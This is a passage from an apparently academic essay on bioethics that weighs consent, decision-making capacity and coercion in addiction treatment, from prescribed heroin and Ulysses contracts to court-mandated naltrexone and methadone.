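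Adrian is a problem for both philosophers. He knows that the electrodes changed him and is happy about it, so he seems to pass Christman's test, but the stimulation may be affecting the reflection behind this answer. Switching it off wouldn't make him a neutral judge, because his compulsions would return and inhibit his reflection too. Mele's test relies on what he asked for and valued earlier, rather than on his present opinion. He asked to be rid of his compulsions. He didn't ask to become talkative, though he may always have wished he could enjoy a dinner with friends. But OCD had been shaping those earlier values since he was 13.

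Under Mele's condition, an involuntary patient's later gratitude is insufficient, because she didn't ask for her capacity to control her mental life to be bypassed and can't arrange that retrospectively. This seems too strict if psychosis had already disabled that capacity, since the drug then had less to bypass and may have restored the capacity. Her gratitude would deserve more weight if the values she held before the illness supported treatment.

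Mele's first exception puts a great deal of weight on the patient's request, and a craving can distort that too.

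## Informed consent when the desire itself is the problem

Ameisen asked for baclofen to lose his craving, so the craving can hardly explain why he asked. But when someone asks a clinic for heroin, her desire for the drug is both why she asks and why she needs treatment. Before prescribing heroin, a doctor has to judge whether she can consent despite that desire.

### What craving can damage

*A Puzzling Anomaly* (Charland 2020) sets out the standard account, on which consent must be informed, voluntary and capable. For consent to be informed, the doctor must disclose the relevant facts and the patient must understand them. Capable consent requires decision-making capacity, which Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum divided into four abilities: understanding the information, appreciating how it applies to oneself, reasoning about the options and expressing a choice. Some ethicists also require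 fairly stable values, since nobody can weigh risks against benefits without caring about some outcomes more than others.

Craving doesn't affect disclosure, which is the doctor's job, and it seldom stops a sober patient from understanding what she hears. John, who bought vodka on leaving rehab, fully understood the danger. On Henden's account, his difficulty was more with appreciation, because the danger meant little to him and he could hardly imagine a sober life. Craving can also distort reasoning. In an earlier paper, *Addiction, Voluntary Choice, and Informed Consent*, Henden cites evidence that addicted people attend selectively to anything associated with their drug, play down its drawbacks and exaggerate its benefits.

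Capacity always concerns a particular decision at a particular time. Zürcher and colleagues point out that a person may be able to decide what to eat but not which treatment to have, and that an assessment holds only for the day it was made. A heroin user might be able to consent to dental surgery in the morning but not to a heroin prescription that night, when in withdrawal. Most researchers measure capacity with the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool, a structured interview that rates the four abilities separately. It gives no total score, because a good rating for understanding can't make up for a serious failure of appreciation. A person with capacity can still make a choice that isn't sensible. Charland's example is a patient who refuses a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds.

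Zürcher and colleagues would add Frankfurt's idea of free will to the criterion of appreciation. A patient would then have capacity only if she wanted to act on the desire behind her decision. Oddly, a willing addict could consent to prescribed heroin, but an unwilling addict who signed because of craving could not, although he may need the treatment just as much.

### The dispute over prescribed heroin

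In heroin-assisted treatment, doctors prescribe pharmaceutical heroin to people who have not been helped by other treatments, usually for injection under supervision. *An ethical defense of safer supply* (Krieger, 2026) cites a review of the randomised trials up to 2012, in which heroin compared well with methadone on staying in treatment, use of street drugs, health and crime. The researchers needed volunteers who could consent to these trials.

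Charland argued in 2002 that researchers should presume these volunteers unable to consent unless they proved otherwise. He had two main reasons. If addiction is by definition compulsive, an addicted person may be unable to refuse an offer of her drug. And if her values change as she moves through craving, use and withdrawal, she has no steady standard for comparing the risks with the benefits. Charland suggested that someone else might consent on a volunteer's behalf, and was not trying to stop the research. By 2020 he conceded that his call to suspend the presumption of capacity might be "unhelpful rhetoric and hyperbole", but he still saw good reason to doubt the capacity of the most severely addicted volunteers.

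The argument from the definition is weak, because a definition of addiction can't establish what a particular volunteer is able to do. Charland meant the argument to protect addicted people from researchers, but it could also make treating them against their will easier. Craigie and Davies (2018), in *Problems of Control*, compare it with the reasoning of English judges in cases about patients who refuse treatment for anorexia. If a compulsion to restrict food undermines a patient's ability to weigh up treatment, a compulsion to drink might do the same, and doctors could then question a drinker's refusal to be treated.

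Foddy and Savulescu (2006), in *Addiction and autonomy*, reply that a sober heroin addict can consent. They argue that only an irresistible force makes a choice non-autonomous, and heroin isn't irresistible, since many people give it up without help. They regard the desire for heroin as a strong appetite, like hunger, which nobody thinks invalidates consent. They also argue that wanting something harmful doesn't prove a person is irrational. Savulescu (2010), in *The Fiction of Affliction in Addiction*, adds that poor self-control is part of the human condition rather than a disease. Dill and Holton (2014), in *The Addict in Us all*, draw on Robinson and Berridge's theory to reach a similar view, that addicted people face the same kind of struggle for self-control as everyone else, though it may be much harder.

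It seems that a desire can make consent involuntary even if the person could resist it. Henden, in *Heroin Addiction and Voluntary Choice* (2013), points out that a robbery victim could refuse to hand over her money, and might refuse in order to prevent some greater harm, but her compliance still isn't voluntary.

### Failed attempts to quit

Kennett, Matthews and Snoek (2013), in *Pleasure and Addiction*, object to the comparison with appetite, drawing on interviews with 69 people dependent on alcohol or opioids. Some still used mainly for pleasure, though they doubted it made their lives pleasurable. Others had enjoyed the drug at first but no longer did, and a third group said they had never really enjoyed it. One man in his sixties told them, "I'm just drinking for drinking sake now."

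Someone who breaks a diet to eat chocolate acts against her judgement that she should abstain because she both wants the chocolate and likes it. Kennett and colleagues argue that in some severe addictions, wanting alone is enough to override judgement, after the person has stopped liking the drug. They take this, together with repeated failure to quit despite great harm, as evidence of compulsion. Foddy and Savulescu could answer that people understate their pleasure because of stigma. But the people Kennett and colleagues interviewed talked freely about enjoying drugs, and several asked whether the interviewers wanted the socially accepted explanation or the truth.

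This is good evidence that some people use drugs in ways they neither enjoy nor approve of, but weaker evidence about their ability to consent. A woman who can't stop herself injecting when heroin is in front of her may be quite able to decide, in an office, whether to join a programme that starts next month. Levy (2015) similarly argues in *Addiction, Autonomy, and Informed Consent* that addiction undermines a person's choices only in certain circumstances. If she has tried methadone twice and gone back to street heroin both times, she also has a sensible reason to accept the prescription, because a safer supply may be her best option.

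Krieger thinks both sides have misunderstood addiction. Addicted people have stable values, since they still care about their health, their freedom and the people close to them, but their control over drug use is unreliable. He argues that addiction impairs the choice between using and not using, but not the choice between two sources of the same drug. Craving gives a heroin user no reason to prefer a clinic to a dealer, so if she picks the clinic, it is probably because she doesn't want to die of an overdose. Timing is the exception, because she might accept a much worse arrangement if it provided heroin today.

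Krieger's argument works best for people who will use heroin whatever the doctor does. For someone who might otherwise have stopped, the prescription also affects the choice between using and not using, and he agrees that addiction impairs that choice. That is a good reason to restrict the treatment, as he recommends, to people who have already tried the alternatives.

Henden's 2013 paper focuses on what the volunteer believes about her options rather than on the strength of her desire. He uses the philosopher Serena Olsaretti's definition, on which a choice is not voluntary if the person makes it only because she believes she has no acceptable alternative. A volunteer may find life on the street intolerable and believe, after years of failure, that she could never abstain. The trial then seems to her the only acceptable option, and her consent might not be voluntary even if she could in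 fact resist heroin.

Taken strictly, this definition would invalidate much ordinary consent. A man with appendicitis agrees to surgery because the alternative is unacceptable, yet nobody thinks his consent is invalid. Critics of Henden gave the example of a woman who joins a cancer trial to live a couple of months longer. He answered that dying sooner might still be an acceptable alternative for her, depending on her circumstances and beliefs, but this doesn't resolve the appendicitis case. His more useful point is that a volunteer for a heroin trial may be wrong to believe that she has no acceptable alternative. Depression, which is common in this group, makes people underestimate what they can do. A doctor can treat the depression and describe the other treatments before asking for consent. Henden and Bærøe (2015), in *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research*, therefore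 favour judging each volunteer separately.

### What the heroin trials can tell us

When Charland reviewed the research in 2020, nobody had properly tested the capacity of people in this group with the MacArthur interviews. The nearest study he found, *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* (Morán-Sánchez, Luna and colleagues, 2016), compared 53 people with a substance use disorder to 50 people without psychiatric problems. Most of the first group could consent to research, and the two groups did not differ significantly. But a study of this size could miss a moderate difference, and Charland notes that it doesn't report how severe the addictions were.

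Volunteers for heroin trials often have serious psychiatric problems. According to Henden, of the 27 people who received heroin in a Geneva trial, 22 had severe depression, 25 had severe anxiety and 18 had attempted suicide. These problems don't prove that a volunteer lacks the capacity to consent, but they are a reason to check.

Henden reports that only a third of the Swiss subjects took part when they had the choice, which is evidence against the idea that addicted people can't refuse free heroin. Charland replies that those who declined may have preferred street heroin, and nobody established what they did next. If they did prefer it, refusing the clinic's heroin would show that they could compare two sources, as Krieger claims, but not that they could choose to abstain.

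The Canadian trials provide some indirect evidence on whether craving drove people's consent. *Differential long-term outcomes for voluntary and involuntary transition* describes NAOMI, which accepted people who had injected opioids daily and had already tried at least two treatments, including methadone. All gave written consent. The researchers randomly assigned 115 to injectable heroin, 25 to injectable hydromorphone (another strong opioid) and 111 to oral methadone. Volunteers therefore had a 46 per cent chance of getting heroin and a 44 per cent chance of getting methadone again. *Telling our stories* describes one man who waited about 11 months for a place in a later trial, SALOME, and another who heard nothing for 16 months. Consent followed by such a long wait doesn't look like an attempt to get the next dose, though both men presumably still wanted heroin when they got in.

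*Yet they failed to do so*, which draws on the experiences of former NAOMI participants, criticises SALOME for admitting people by lottery and then, after a year, encouraging them to return to conventional treatments such as methadone. A volunteer can understand at the outset that the heroin will stop after a year and still misjudge how she will feel when it does. Even if she has the capacity to consent, the offer may take advantage of the fact that she can't get the treatment anywhere else.

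Passing a capacity test isn't conclusive either. *From Opioid Overdose to LVAD Refusals* (Smith, Smolenski and colleagues, 2024) discusses patients who refuse further care after naloxone, an opioid antagonist, has reversed an overdose. Marshall and colleagues argue that some of these patients appear to meet the usual criteria for capacity but do not refuse autonomously. Henden similarly doubts that standard interviews take proper account of emotions and values, the things craving is most likely to affect.

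On this evidence, it seems wrong to presume that heroin users lack capacity, but also wrong to accept a signature without further inquiry. A doctor can ask for consent when the patient is neither intoxicated nor in withdrawal, and schedule the first dose late enough that it can't relieve today's craving. The doctor can also ask the patient to explain what would happen if they refused. If the patient can describe a realistic alternative and give a reason for not choosing it, that is better evidence of capacity than being able to repeat the risks.

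### Binding one's later self

A patient whose judgement is better on some days than others could use a good day to decide for the bad ones. She could do this with an advance directive, an instruction meant to bind her later treatment. If she intends it to override her own later refusal, ethicists call it a Ulysses contract. The name comes from Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release.

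A woman with bipolar disorder who feels wonderful and refuses all help when manic might write a directive while she is well, consenting in advance to treatment she would later refuse. She describes her early signs of mania, such as sleeping three hours a night and giving away her savings. She states which drugs she accepts, how long a hospital may keep her and who should look after her children. In the Netherlands, anyone aged 16 or over with capacity can make such a directive, but a judge must still authorise compulsory treatment when it is needed.

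In Washington State, a hospital can use a patient's advance directive to admit her over her objection for up to 14 days, but only after clinicians find that she has lost capacity. She can revoke the directive whenever she has capacity, and when writing it she chooses whether she can also revoke it without capacity. The directive is a true Ulysses contract only if she gives up that power. Advance directives have less force in England, where a patient can refuse a treatment in advance but can't oblige doctors to provide one. Doctors who detain her under the Mental Health Act can also override most of her refusals of psychiatric treatment.

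Advance refusals have had some success in court. Nancy Hargrave, who had schizophrenia, used a directive to refuse psychiatric medication. A Vermont law let judges override such directives for committed patients. In 2003 a federal appeals court ruled that the law discriminated against people with mental illness because it made their directives easier to override than other people's.

Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed the answers of 565 people with bipolar disorder to a British internet survey and found that 82 per cent favoured the idea of binding themselves. Most supporters said their thinking became distorted when they were ill. The 12 per cent who were against it raised practical problems and human rights concerns, and some thought their judgement was still valid when they were ill.

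Trials have tested milder arrangements, in which patients and staff plan ahead but the patient can still refuse. Henderson and colleagues (2004) gave half of 160 English patients a joint crisis plan. Over the next 15 months, 13 per cent of those with a plan had a compulsory admission, against 27 per cent of those without. A larger English trial by Thornicroft and colleagues (2013), with 569 patients, found no real difference, with 18 per cent admitted compulsorily in the plan group and 20 per cent in the other. In a French trial of 394 patients, Tinland and colleagues (2022) offered some of them help from peer workers in writing directives. Within a year, 27 per cent of those offered help had a compulsory admission, against 40 per cent of the rest. Planning ahead may therefore prevent some compulsory treatment. Since none of these plans overrode a refusal, the trials don't show what happens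 when one does.

People with addictions have mostly bound themselves with penalties. Anker and Crowley (1982) describe a cocaine clinic in Denver where patients could write a damaging letter about themselves, such as a doctor's confession to the licensing board. The clinic would post it if a urine test found cocaine. Of 67 patients, 32 agreed to such a contract. More than 80 per cent of them stayed off cocaine while the contract lasted, about three months on average, but over half relapsed afterwards. The patients who refused did much worse, though they were probably less determined to begin with.

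Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) ran an experiment in the Philippines that offered smokers a savings account on the condition that they would lose the money if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11 per cent accepted. A year after the offer, smokers who had received it were about three percentage points more likely to pass a surprise test than those who hadn't. Like disulfiram, these contracts attach a penalty to giving in and may leave the desire as it was. A long-acting naltrexone injection commits the patient more firmly, for about a month.

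The usual argument for siding with the earlier self is that she represents the longer part of the person's life. Kennett and colleagues cite Ronald Dworkin's distinction between experiential interests, such as enjoying a warm bath, and critical interests in how one's life goes as a whole. They argue that someone can be autonomous only if she can plan and keep to her plans, so her reflective judgement deserves priority. But the later self has to take the drug, and she may know something the earlier self did not, such as how bad its side effects are. The earlier self can also be mistaken, since calm patients misjudge what craving will be like.

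When the woman with bipolar disorder becomes manic, clinicians can find that she has lost capacity, so her directive overrides a refusal that would have carried little legal weight even without it. But a drinker who changes his mind at eight in the evening will usually pass a capacity test, and if he has capacity, his refusal revokes his contract. If a craving addict can consent to heroin, as Foddy and Savulescu argue, he can also revoke the contract. To enforce it, one must hold either that craving can remove capacity, as Charland does, or that a capable person may give up the right to change his mind.

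We accept the last of these for the naltrexone injection, partly because it lasts only a month and nobody has to hold the patient down. A contract that let staff lock him in a ward would need much stronger evidence that he still wanted it. His choice to sign the contract again after going through an episode under it would be one source of such evidence.

### Consenting to new values

Even a calm and capable patient may be unable to learn what she most needs to know before she decides. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), discusses experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. She imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. Her vampire friends all love it, but becoming vampires may have changed what they like, and she can't know what it is like until she is one. Paul thinks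 having a first child can be similar.

This is a problem for the model of choice in which people multiply the value of each outcome by its probability. They don't know the value of the new life, and the values they assign to outcomes will change. Paul suggests that they can instead choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), keeps the arithmetic and gives weight to both present and future values. Suppose a drinker rates his present life at 6 and a sober life at 3, but once sober would rate sobriety at 9 and drinking at 2. If his present values get weight w and his future values the rest, sobriety scores

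3w + 9(1 − w),

and drinking scores

6w + 2(1 − w).

With equal weights, sobriety wins by 6 to 4, and it wins whenever w is below 0.7, but it is hard to say what w should be. The method also favours any treatment that leaves people very pleased with the result. A drug that made the man delighted with everything, so that he rated sobriety at 20, would score even higher.

Trial results don't remove this difficulty. Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy argue in *Transformative Treatments* (2018) that if a treatment changes what patients value, their answers when researchers later ask how they are doing reflect their new values. A patient who reads that 80 per cent of those treated were glad they had the treatment still has to decide how much weight to give their opinion.

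Psychedelic therapy has made this a practical question. Bogenschutz and colleagues (2022) gave 95 people with alcohol use disorder psychotherapy plus either psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, or an antihistamine. Over the following 32 weeks, the psilocybin group drank heavily on about 10 per cent of days and the antihistamine group on about 24 per cent. Nearly all participants correctly guessed which drug they had taken, so expectations may explain part of the difference.

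These patients wanted to drink less, but psilocybin may change more than drinking. MacLean and colleagues (2011) found that volunteers who had a full mystical experience on psilocybin became more open to new ideas and experiences, and were still more open than before over a year later. Timmermann and colleagues (2021) surveyed people attending psychedelic ceremonies and found that their beliefs shifted away from the view that the world is purely physical, though some may have attended because they wanted such a change. A later study by Nayak and colleagues followed people before and after they took psychedelics and found little change in whether they were atheists or believers.

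Smith and Sisti (2021) conclude that doctors should discuss possible changes in personality and outlook before giving psilocybin, in more detail than they would for most psychiatric drugs. A patient can consent to the drug even though no description can convey a mystical experience. A man can likewise consent to an amputation without knowing what life with one leg is like, provided he knows he will lose the leg and how other people have managed. Paul's argument is about whether a choice can be rational, whereas consent is about who has the authority to take the risk, and a patient can have that authority even if she can't calculate whether the risk is worth taking.

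Consent can therefore cover a change of values if the doctor explains what kind of change may occur and how often. A religious patient who is told that a few people come to see their faith differently could decide to keep drinking instead. A patient told only that the drug treats alcohol problems has not consented to that risk, even if she is later delighted with her new outlook.

Even a full warning about a drug's effects doesn't cover how a therapist might use them. Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2015) found that LSD made ten healthy volunteers more suggestible, so a therapist with strong spiritual views could pass those views on to a patient who would normally have argued. Physical touch raises a similar problem, because patients may welcome closeness during a session that they wouldn't have accepted before it. Therapists can agree limits with the patient beforehand and let her tighten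 them at any point. If she asks to loosen them while the drug is working, they should wait until it has worn off and ask her again.

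## Treatment under legal pressure

Mandated treatment is treatment that a court or other authority orders, or that someone accepts under threat of a penalty. It covers such different situations that an argument for one may not work for another. A defendant who accepts methadone to avoid prison may be sober, well informed and able to weigh his options, in which case any defect in his consent comes from the threat rather than from his craving.

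### Commitment, court offers and ultimatums

Compulsory commitment gives the patient no choice. In Norway, the authorities can hold an adult in hospital for up to three months if drug use seriously endangers his health and voluntary help has not been enough, even if he has committed no crime. *Perceived coercion to enter treatment among involuntarily and voluntarily admitted patients* (Opsal, Kristensen and colleagues, 2016) reports about 150 of these decisions a year and cites a survey that found some form of compulsory commitment in 73 of 90 countries. *The Drug Treatment Debate* (2024), by the Drug Policy Alliance, an advocacy group that wants treatment to be voluntary, reports that American states are expanding the use of compulsory commitment.

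A defendant may be allowed to choose between treatment and prison. Stevens (2011), in *The Ethics and Effectiveness of Coerced Treatment of People who use Drugs*, calls this quasi-compulsory treatment. He considers compulsory treatment, which the defendant cannot refuse, unethical for everyone because it violates informed consent. But he thinks a quasi-compulsory offer may be acceptable if the offender is dependent on drugs and would otherwise face a punishment that is justified and more restrictive than the treatment.

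Informal pressure comes from people such as a wife who threatens to leave. Employers, schools and welfare offices can also make treatment a condition of something a person needs. Urbanoski (2010), in *Coerced addiction treatment*, calls these pressures and legal ones "social controls". She uses "coercion" only when patients feel they lacked control over the decision to enter treatment.

Many researchers are less careful with these terms. Zaller, Gorvine and colleagues (2022), in *Providing substance use disorder treatment in correctional settings*, found studies that used "coerced", "mandated", "involuntary" and "criminal justice referral" as synonyms, sometimes within one article. This makes the studies' results hard to interpret. If a study compares patients sent by a court with "voluntary" patients, the voluntary group may include people whose employers have threatened to fire them. Similar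 results in the two groups might then mean only that legal threats and threats from employers work about equally well.

The groups may also differ in how ill they are. Urbanoski reports that patients under legal mandates tend to be younger and at an earlier stage of addiction. Suppose half of patients with mild addictions recover and a fifth of those with severe addictions do, whether or not a court referred them. If 80 of 100 court-referred patients have mild addictions, compared with 40 of 100 other patients, then 44 of the court-referred patients and 32 of the others will recover, and the court will seem to have helped even though it made no difference.

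### Caplan's case for forced naltrexone

In *Denying autonomy in order to create it*, the bioethicist Caplan (2008) defends compulsory addiction treatment because it can serve autonomy. Doctors normally respect a competent patient's refusal because the choice is the patient's own. But Caplan argues that someone can reason well enough to be competent and still not be autonomous, because autonomy also requires freedom from coercion, and addiction is coercive. If a fairly safe medicine can remove that coercion, forcing a patient to take it for a limited time may restore more autonomy than it takes away. The patient can then decide whether to continue.

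Caplan compares this to rehabilitation after a devastating injury. Staff may keep treating a patient who asks them to stop, because they expect him to adapt. Naltrexone seems to suit the argument because it blocks the effects of heroin, isn't addictive, and wears off. An opinion piece in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) defends mandated treatment more generally on similar grounds, replying to critics that "addiction itself saps that autonomy".

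The weakest premise is that addiction coerces people. Foddy and Savulescu reject it, and Levy thinks addiction undermines choice only in some circumstances. If addiction impairs choice mainly when heroin is within reach, someone who calmly refuses treatment in a courtroom may be choosing as autonomously as anyone else.

Naltrexone may also be the wrong drug for the purpose, because someone who has had the injection can still crave heroin even though he has no reason to take it. The drug is then closer to a restraint on what he does than a change in what he wants. A month without heroin might let the craving fade or give the patient time to think, but Caplan would need evidence that this happens.

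The argument also limits what a court may do if the patient refuses a second injection. If the first has restored her autonomy, her refusal should stand. If it hasn't, the court needs some reason to expect that a second month on the drug will restore it. A court that took every refusal as proof of continuing addiction could go on injecting her indefinitely in the name of her autonomy.

Naltrexone treatment also carries a risk of fatal overdose. People who stop using heroin lose their tolerance to it, and because naltrexone blocks heroin's effects, someone who takes heroin while on it may feel nothing. Effectiveness Bank, a British digest of addiction research, reports a warning from experts convened by the World Health Organization that the same dose can kill a few hours later, as the blockade weakens. Some of the highest death rates ever recorded among drug users were in Australian patients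 who took naltrexone tablets after detoxification. With monthly injections, patients face the risk when the injections end. Prison carries a similar risk, since overdose deaths are especially common just after release.

British guidelines therefore advise doctors to select patients who are fully committed to abstinence and have stable, supportive surroundings. Someone who has to be forced to take naltrexone is unlikely to be that committed, so the patients Caplan has in mind may be among those most at risk from the drug.

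### Monthly injections in drug courts

The first drug court opened in Miami-Dade County, Florida, in 1989. *Effectiveness of legally mandated non-custodial drug and alcohol treatment orders* (Campbell, Cowie and colleagues, 2026) reviews programmes in which participants attend treatment and take random urine tests under a court's supervision. The court can reward progress and punish failure, and many drug courts can jail a participant who fails.

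Long-acting naltrexone appeals to these courts because a medical professional injects it once a month and participants can't sell their doses, as they can with methadone. Hyatt and Lobmaier (2020), in *Medication assisted treatment (MAT) in criminal justice settings as a double-edged sword*, cite an earlier survey in which 18 per cent of drug courts offered naltrexone and 8 per cent offered the injection, while 56 per cent offered agonists such as methadone. They think the injection has almost certainly spread since, helped by marketing aimed at judges and other officials.

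Many participants, however, get no medicine. Zaller and colleagues cite a survey of 832 drug courts and similar courts, in which 86 per cent of the courts would authorise medication for opioid addiction but only 14 per cent of participants with that diagnosis were taking any. For many of them, the court's failure to provide effective treatment may matter more than the risk of forced treatment.

Courts differ in what they tell participants about the injection. Physicians for Human Rights studied drug courts in three states and found that staff without clinical training sometimes made medical decisions, and that courts explained the options in different ways. Hyatt and Lobmaier add that courts vary considerably in how they tell participants that the injection cannot be reversed. A participant who regrets the injection has to wait about a month for it to wear off, whereas one who regrets starting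 methadone can stop and go through five to ten days of withdrawal. Participants also need to know that ordinary doses of opioid painkillers may not work if they are injured while the injection is active, and that heroin will be more dangerous afterwards.

In the largest study that Hyatt and Lobmaier discuss, 43 per cent of volunteers with criminal histories relapsed on injected naltrexone, against 64 per cent of the comparison group. With longer follow-up, the groups did not differ significantly in relapse or imprisonment. This is some evidence that a period on naltrexone doesn't give people lasting control over their drug use. It doesn't refute Caplan, because a person could regain her autonomy and then freely choose heroin. But if many people do that, a court can't treat relapse as proof that someone needs more compulsory treatment.

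Hyatt and Lobmaier want courts to adopt the consent rules that govern medical research. They describe a study of another long-acting naltrexone preparation in which researchers told people on probation and parole that taking part would not affect their legal status and that they could stop at any time. A court that followed these rules fully would no longer be mandating naltrexone, because participants could refuse it without penalty. That seems a good result, and the court could still require some form of treatment while leaving the choice of medicine to the participant and a doctor.

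### Can methadone be justified without consent?

D'Hotman, Pugh and Douglas (2018), in *When is coercive methadone therapy justified?*, defend offers of methadone in return for a shorter prison term. They doubt that such an offer invalidates consent, but they assume for the sake of argument that it does. They also assume, unlike Caplan, that a heroin-dependent offender can be competent to refuse. Their main argument has four steps:

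1. The state may restrict convicted offenders' freedom without their consent, partly in order to prevent further crime. It already does so with prison and probation.
2. Methadone treatment prevents further crime, and often does so better than prison.
3. Methadone given without valid consent is no worse for the offender than prison. It does less harm and does not clearly interfere more with his autonomy, body or mind.
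4. So if prison is permissible, methadone without valid consent is typically permissible too.

For the second step, they cite an estimate from New South Wales that for every 100 people on methadone for a year there were 57 fewer break-ins, 56 fewer vehicle thefts and 12 fewer robberies. They also report that methadone programmes halve deaths among heroin users who enrol, and that patients who enter under coercion do as well as volunteers.

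One objection is that a competent adult is the best judge of his own interests, so nobody should treat him for his own good. D'Hotman and colleagues reply that preventing burglary benefits other people. John Stuart Mill, the usual authority for this objection, allowed coercion to prevent harm to others. D'Hotman and colleagues need to show only that strong enough reasons can override the right to refuse treatment, or that someone can lose some of that right's protection by committing a crime. They don't claim that the public good always outweighs an individual's rights.

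Another objection is that methadone, unlike confinement in prison, enters the body. They answer that freedom to move and to see other people is also central to autonomy. Most people accept that the police may swab a suspect's mouth for DNA without consent. Methadone is more intrusive than a swab, but not obviously more intrusive than years in prison.

The objection from mental interference is harder for D'Hotman and colleagues to answer. Methadone acts directly on the brain to suppress the desire for heroin, and they grant that brainwashing an offender seems wrong even if it does him no harm. They point out that advertising and computer games also manipulate desires, and that prison can badly damage a person's mind. Defenders of the objection could say that prison and advertising work through a person's own psychology, whereas methadone does not. D'Hotman and colleagues see no reason why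 that difference should matter morally, but they leave open that someone may find one.

One possible answer comes from Mele's account, on which the brainwashers wronged Beth by bypassing her capacity to assess and revise her values, whether or not they harmed her. A miserable prisoner can still question what he is being taught in prison. But methadone bypasses this capacity only mildly, because it largely satisfies the desire for an opioid and does not change the patient's values. The argument is therefore more convincing for methadone than it would be for a drug that made offenders want to obey the law.

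Some people object that methadone is too soft a punishment. D'Hotman and colleagues reply that a court could add a fine, community service or a short period of detention. Others reject the comparison with prison because they think prison itself is unjustified. D'Hotman and colleagues reply that even severe critics of today's prisons, such as Richard Lippke and Victor Tadros, accept that some milder form of imprisonment could be justified, and that methadone would usually be less harmful than that too. They accept that legal drugs and free treatment may one day make coercion unnecessary, but doubt that governments will soon try this.

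If the argument succeeds, imposing a preference change is sometimes permissible. But because the argument depends on a comparison with prison, it supports forcing methadone only on someone who could justifiably have been imprisoned, and not, for example, on someone who would otherwise have paid a small fine.

### Does a mandate expand freedom?

That limit matters in an exchange in the May–June 2026 issue of the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*. In *Mandated Drug Treatment in the Criminal Legal System*, Brendan Saloner (2026) gives a qualified defence of requiring treatment instead of jail for low-level offences that stem from addiction. He thinks mandates work, though less well than many supporters say. He accepts that heavy policing of marginalised communities and the shortage of voluntary treatment are reasons to restrict mandates, but weighs these reasons against public safety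 and the offender's own good.

Saloner argues that mandated treatment can expand freedom if it meets three criteria. It must be likely to benefit someone who is chronically unstable. The court's oversight must be limited and proportionate to the original offence. The loss of liberty must help expand the freedom of both the participant and the community.

In *Rethinking Mandated Drug Treatment*, the addiction physicians Holland and O'Donnell (2026) doubt that a jurisdiction that criminalises drug use and offers little support can meet these criteria. On the first criterion, they object that Saloner's evidence of benefit compares drug courts with prison, which makes addiction worse. They know of no good evidence that mandated treatment is better than a more suitable alternative. They also say that their patients' instability usually comes from poverty, insecure housing or childhood trauma,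 and that a criminal case can make it harder to find a home or a job.

They expect courts to break the second criterion in practice. Many of their patients face minor drug charges that don't lead to jail. If judges could mandate treatment, these patients might come under court supervision they would otherwise have avoided. Past experience suggests this would affect disadvantaged groups most. They also question whether the original offence is a fair measure, since someone may use drugs in public because they are homeless.

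On the third criterion, Holland and O'Donnell ask whose freedom counts and how to measure it. Saloner regards decriminalisation as a success in Portugal and a failure in Oregon. Holland and O'Donnell attribute Portugal's better record on drug harms partly to the voluntary treatment and social support it had built up beforehand. But if freedom means fewer people in prison, they think Oregon succeeded too.

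Holland and O'Donnell go too far in saying they are "quite certain" that a mandate rules out likely benefit, because the studies they cite leave the question open. Their point about minor offences is stronger, and it also applies to D'Hotman and colleagues' argument. A legislature could address this point by allowing a mandate only where the court would otherwise have imposed a jail term, and by limiting supervision to the length of that term. Even then, prosecutors might bring more serious charges to get people into treatment, so someone would have to check whether the number of people under supervision was rising.

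### What the outcome studies compare

The best-known review of compulsory treatment, by Werb and colleagues (2016), found only nine suitable studies. Two reported benefits and two reported more reoffending, while the rest found no clear effect or had no comparison group. The treatments ranged from drug detention centres to outpatient groups, so even a clear average would have been little guide to how well any one of them worked. Zaller and colleagues also cite a review by Parhar and colleagues of 129 studies of treatment for offenders, in which voluntary treatment had significant benefits and mandated treatment was largely ineffective. But people who volunteer may be more determined to change, and some of them might have done well without treatment.

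Campbell and colleagues reviewed studies of the health effects of treatment orders that don't involve custody. They found 11 studies with 4,643 participants, all of drug or alcohol courts in the United States and Australia. None measured quality of life or general functioning. The only usable figures on positive drug tests came from a naltrexone trial with ten participants. In a much larger study, drug-court participants were about as likely as the comparison group to report feeling depressed. The reviewers rated the certainty of all this evidence as very low, and many of the comparison groups had also received treatment or supervision. The review therefore doesn't establish whether drug courts improve health.

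Whether a programme seems to work can depend on which outcome is measured. Zaller and colleagues describe a large randomised trial in which regular drug tests, with penalties for failing, halved positive results among people on probation but did not reduce reoffending. Other research on drug courts and similar courts found less reoffending but no change in drug use. A fall in positive tests may not mean that people want drugs any less. Someone who stays off drugs because a positive test means jail is in much the same position as a drinker on disulfiram. Urbanoski cites evidence that the early benefits of legal mandates fade once the threat ends.

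Many studies measure only whether people stay in treatment. In one study cited by Hyatt and Lobmaier, offenders ordered into therapy by a court were less motivated than the others, but their odds of staying were about eleven times as high. This is unsurprising if leaving could mean prison. Urbanoski reports that legal pressure is associated with longer stays but less mental engagement, and that some patients comply only outwardly.

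A mandate can also affect people who are not under it, because a clinic with few places may turn away someone who asked for treatment when it admits an unwilling patient. Zaller and colleagues suggest offering small payments for negative drug tests instead of mandates. In an analysis for Washington State, this approach had the best ratio of benefits to costs among dozens of interventions.

### Feeling coerced

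Legal status is a poor guide to whether patients feel coerced. Urbanoski cites a study of people entering outpatient counselling. A third of those under a legal mandate reported no coercion, as did two-thirds of those whose employers had required treatment. More than a third of those who had referred themselves reported at least some coercion.

Opsal and colleagues compared 63 involuntary patients on Norwegian addiction wards with 129 voluntary ones. Average scores on a questionnaire about perceived coercion were almost the same, at 76.2 for the involuntary patients and 78.0 for the voluntary ones. Eighty-six per cent of the involuntary patients and 92 per cent of the voluntary patients reported coercion from at least one source. Only about two-thirds of the involuntary patients agreed that they had felt pressure to enter treatment because the law required it, as did 12 per cent of the voluntary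 patients.

The total score is misleading, though, because the questionnaire counts pressure from oneself as coercion. One item asks whether patients feel pressure to take part because they know they are addicted and need help to get off drugs or alcohol. Someone who agrees may be expressing a second-order volition to stop, which is close to the opposite of having treatment imposed on them. Voluntary patients scored higher on pressure from themselves, and involuntary patients on legal pressure. The researchers also excluded anyone who stayed less than three weeks. This removed 69 voluntary patients but only 12 involuntary ones, perhaps because voluntary patients who disliked the ward could leave.

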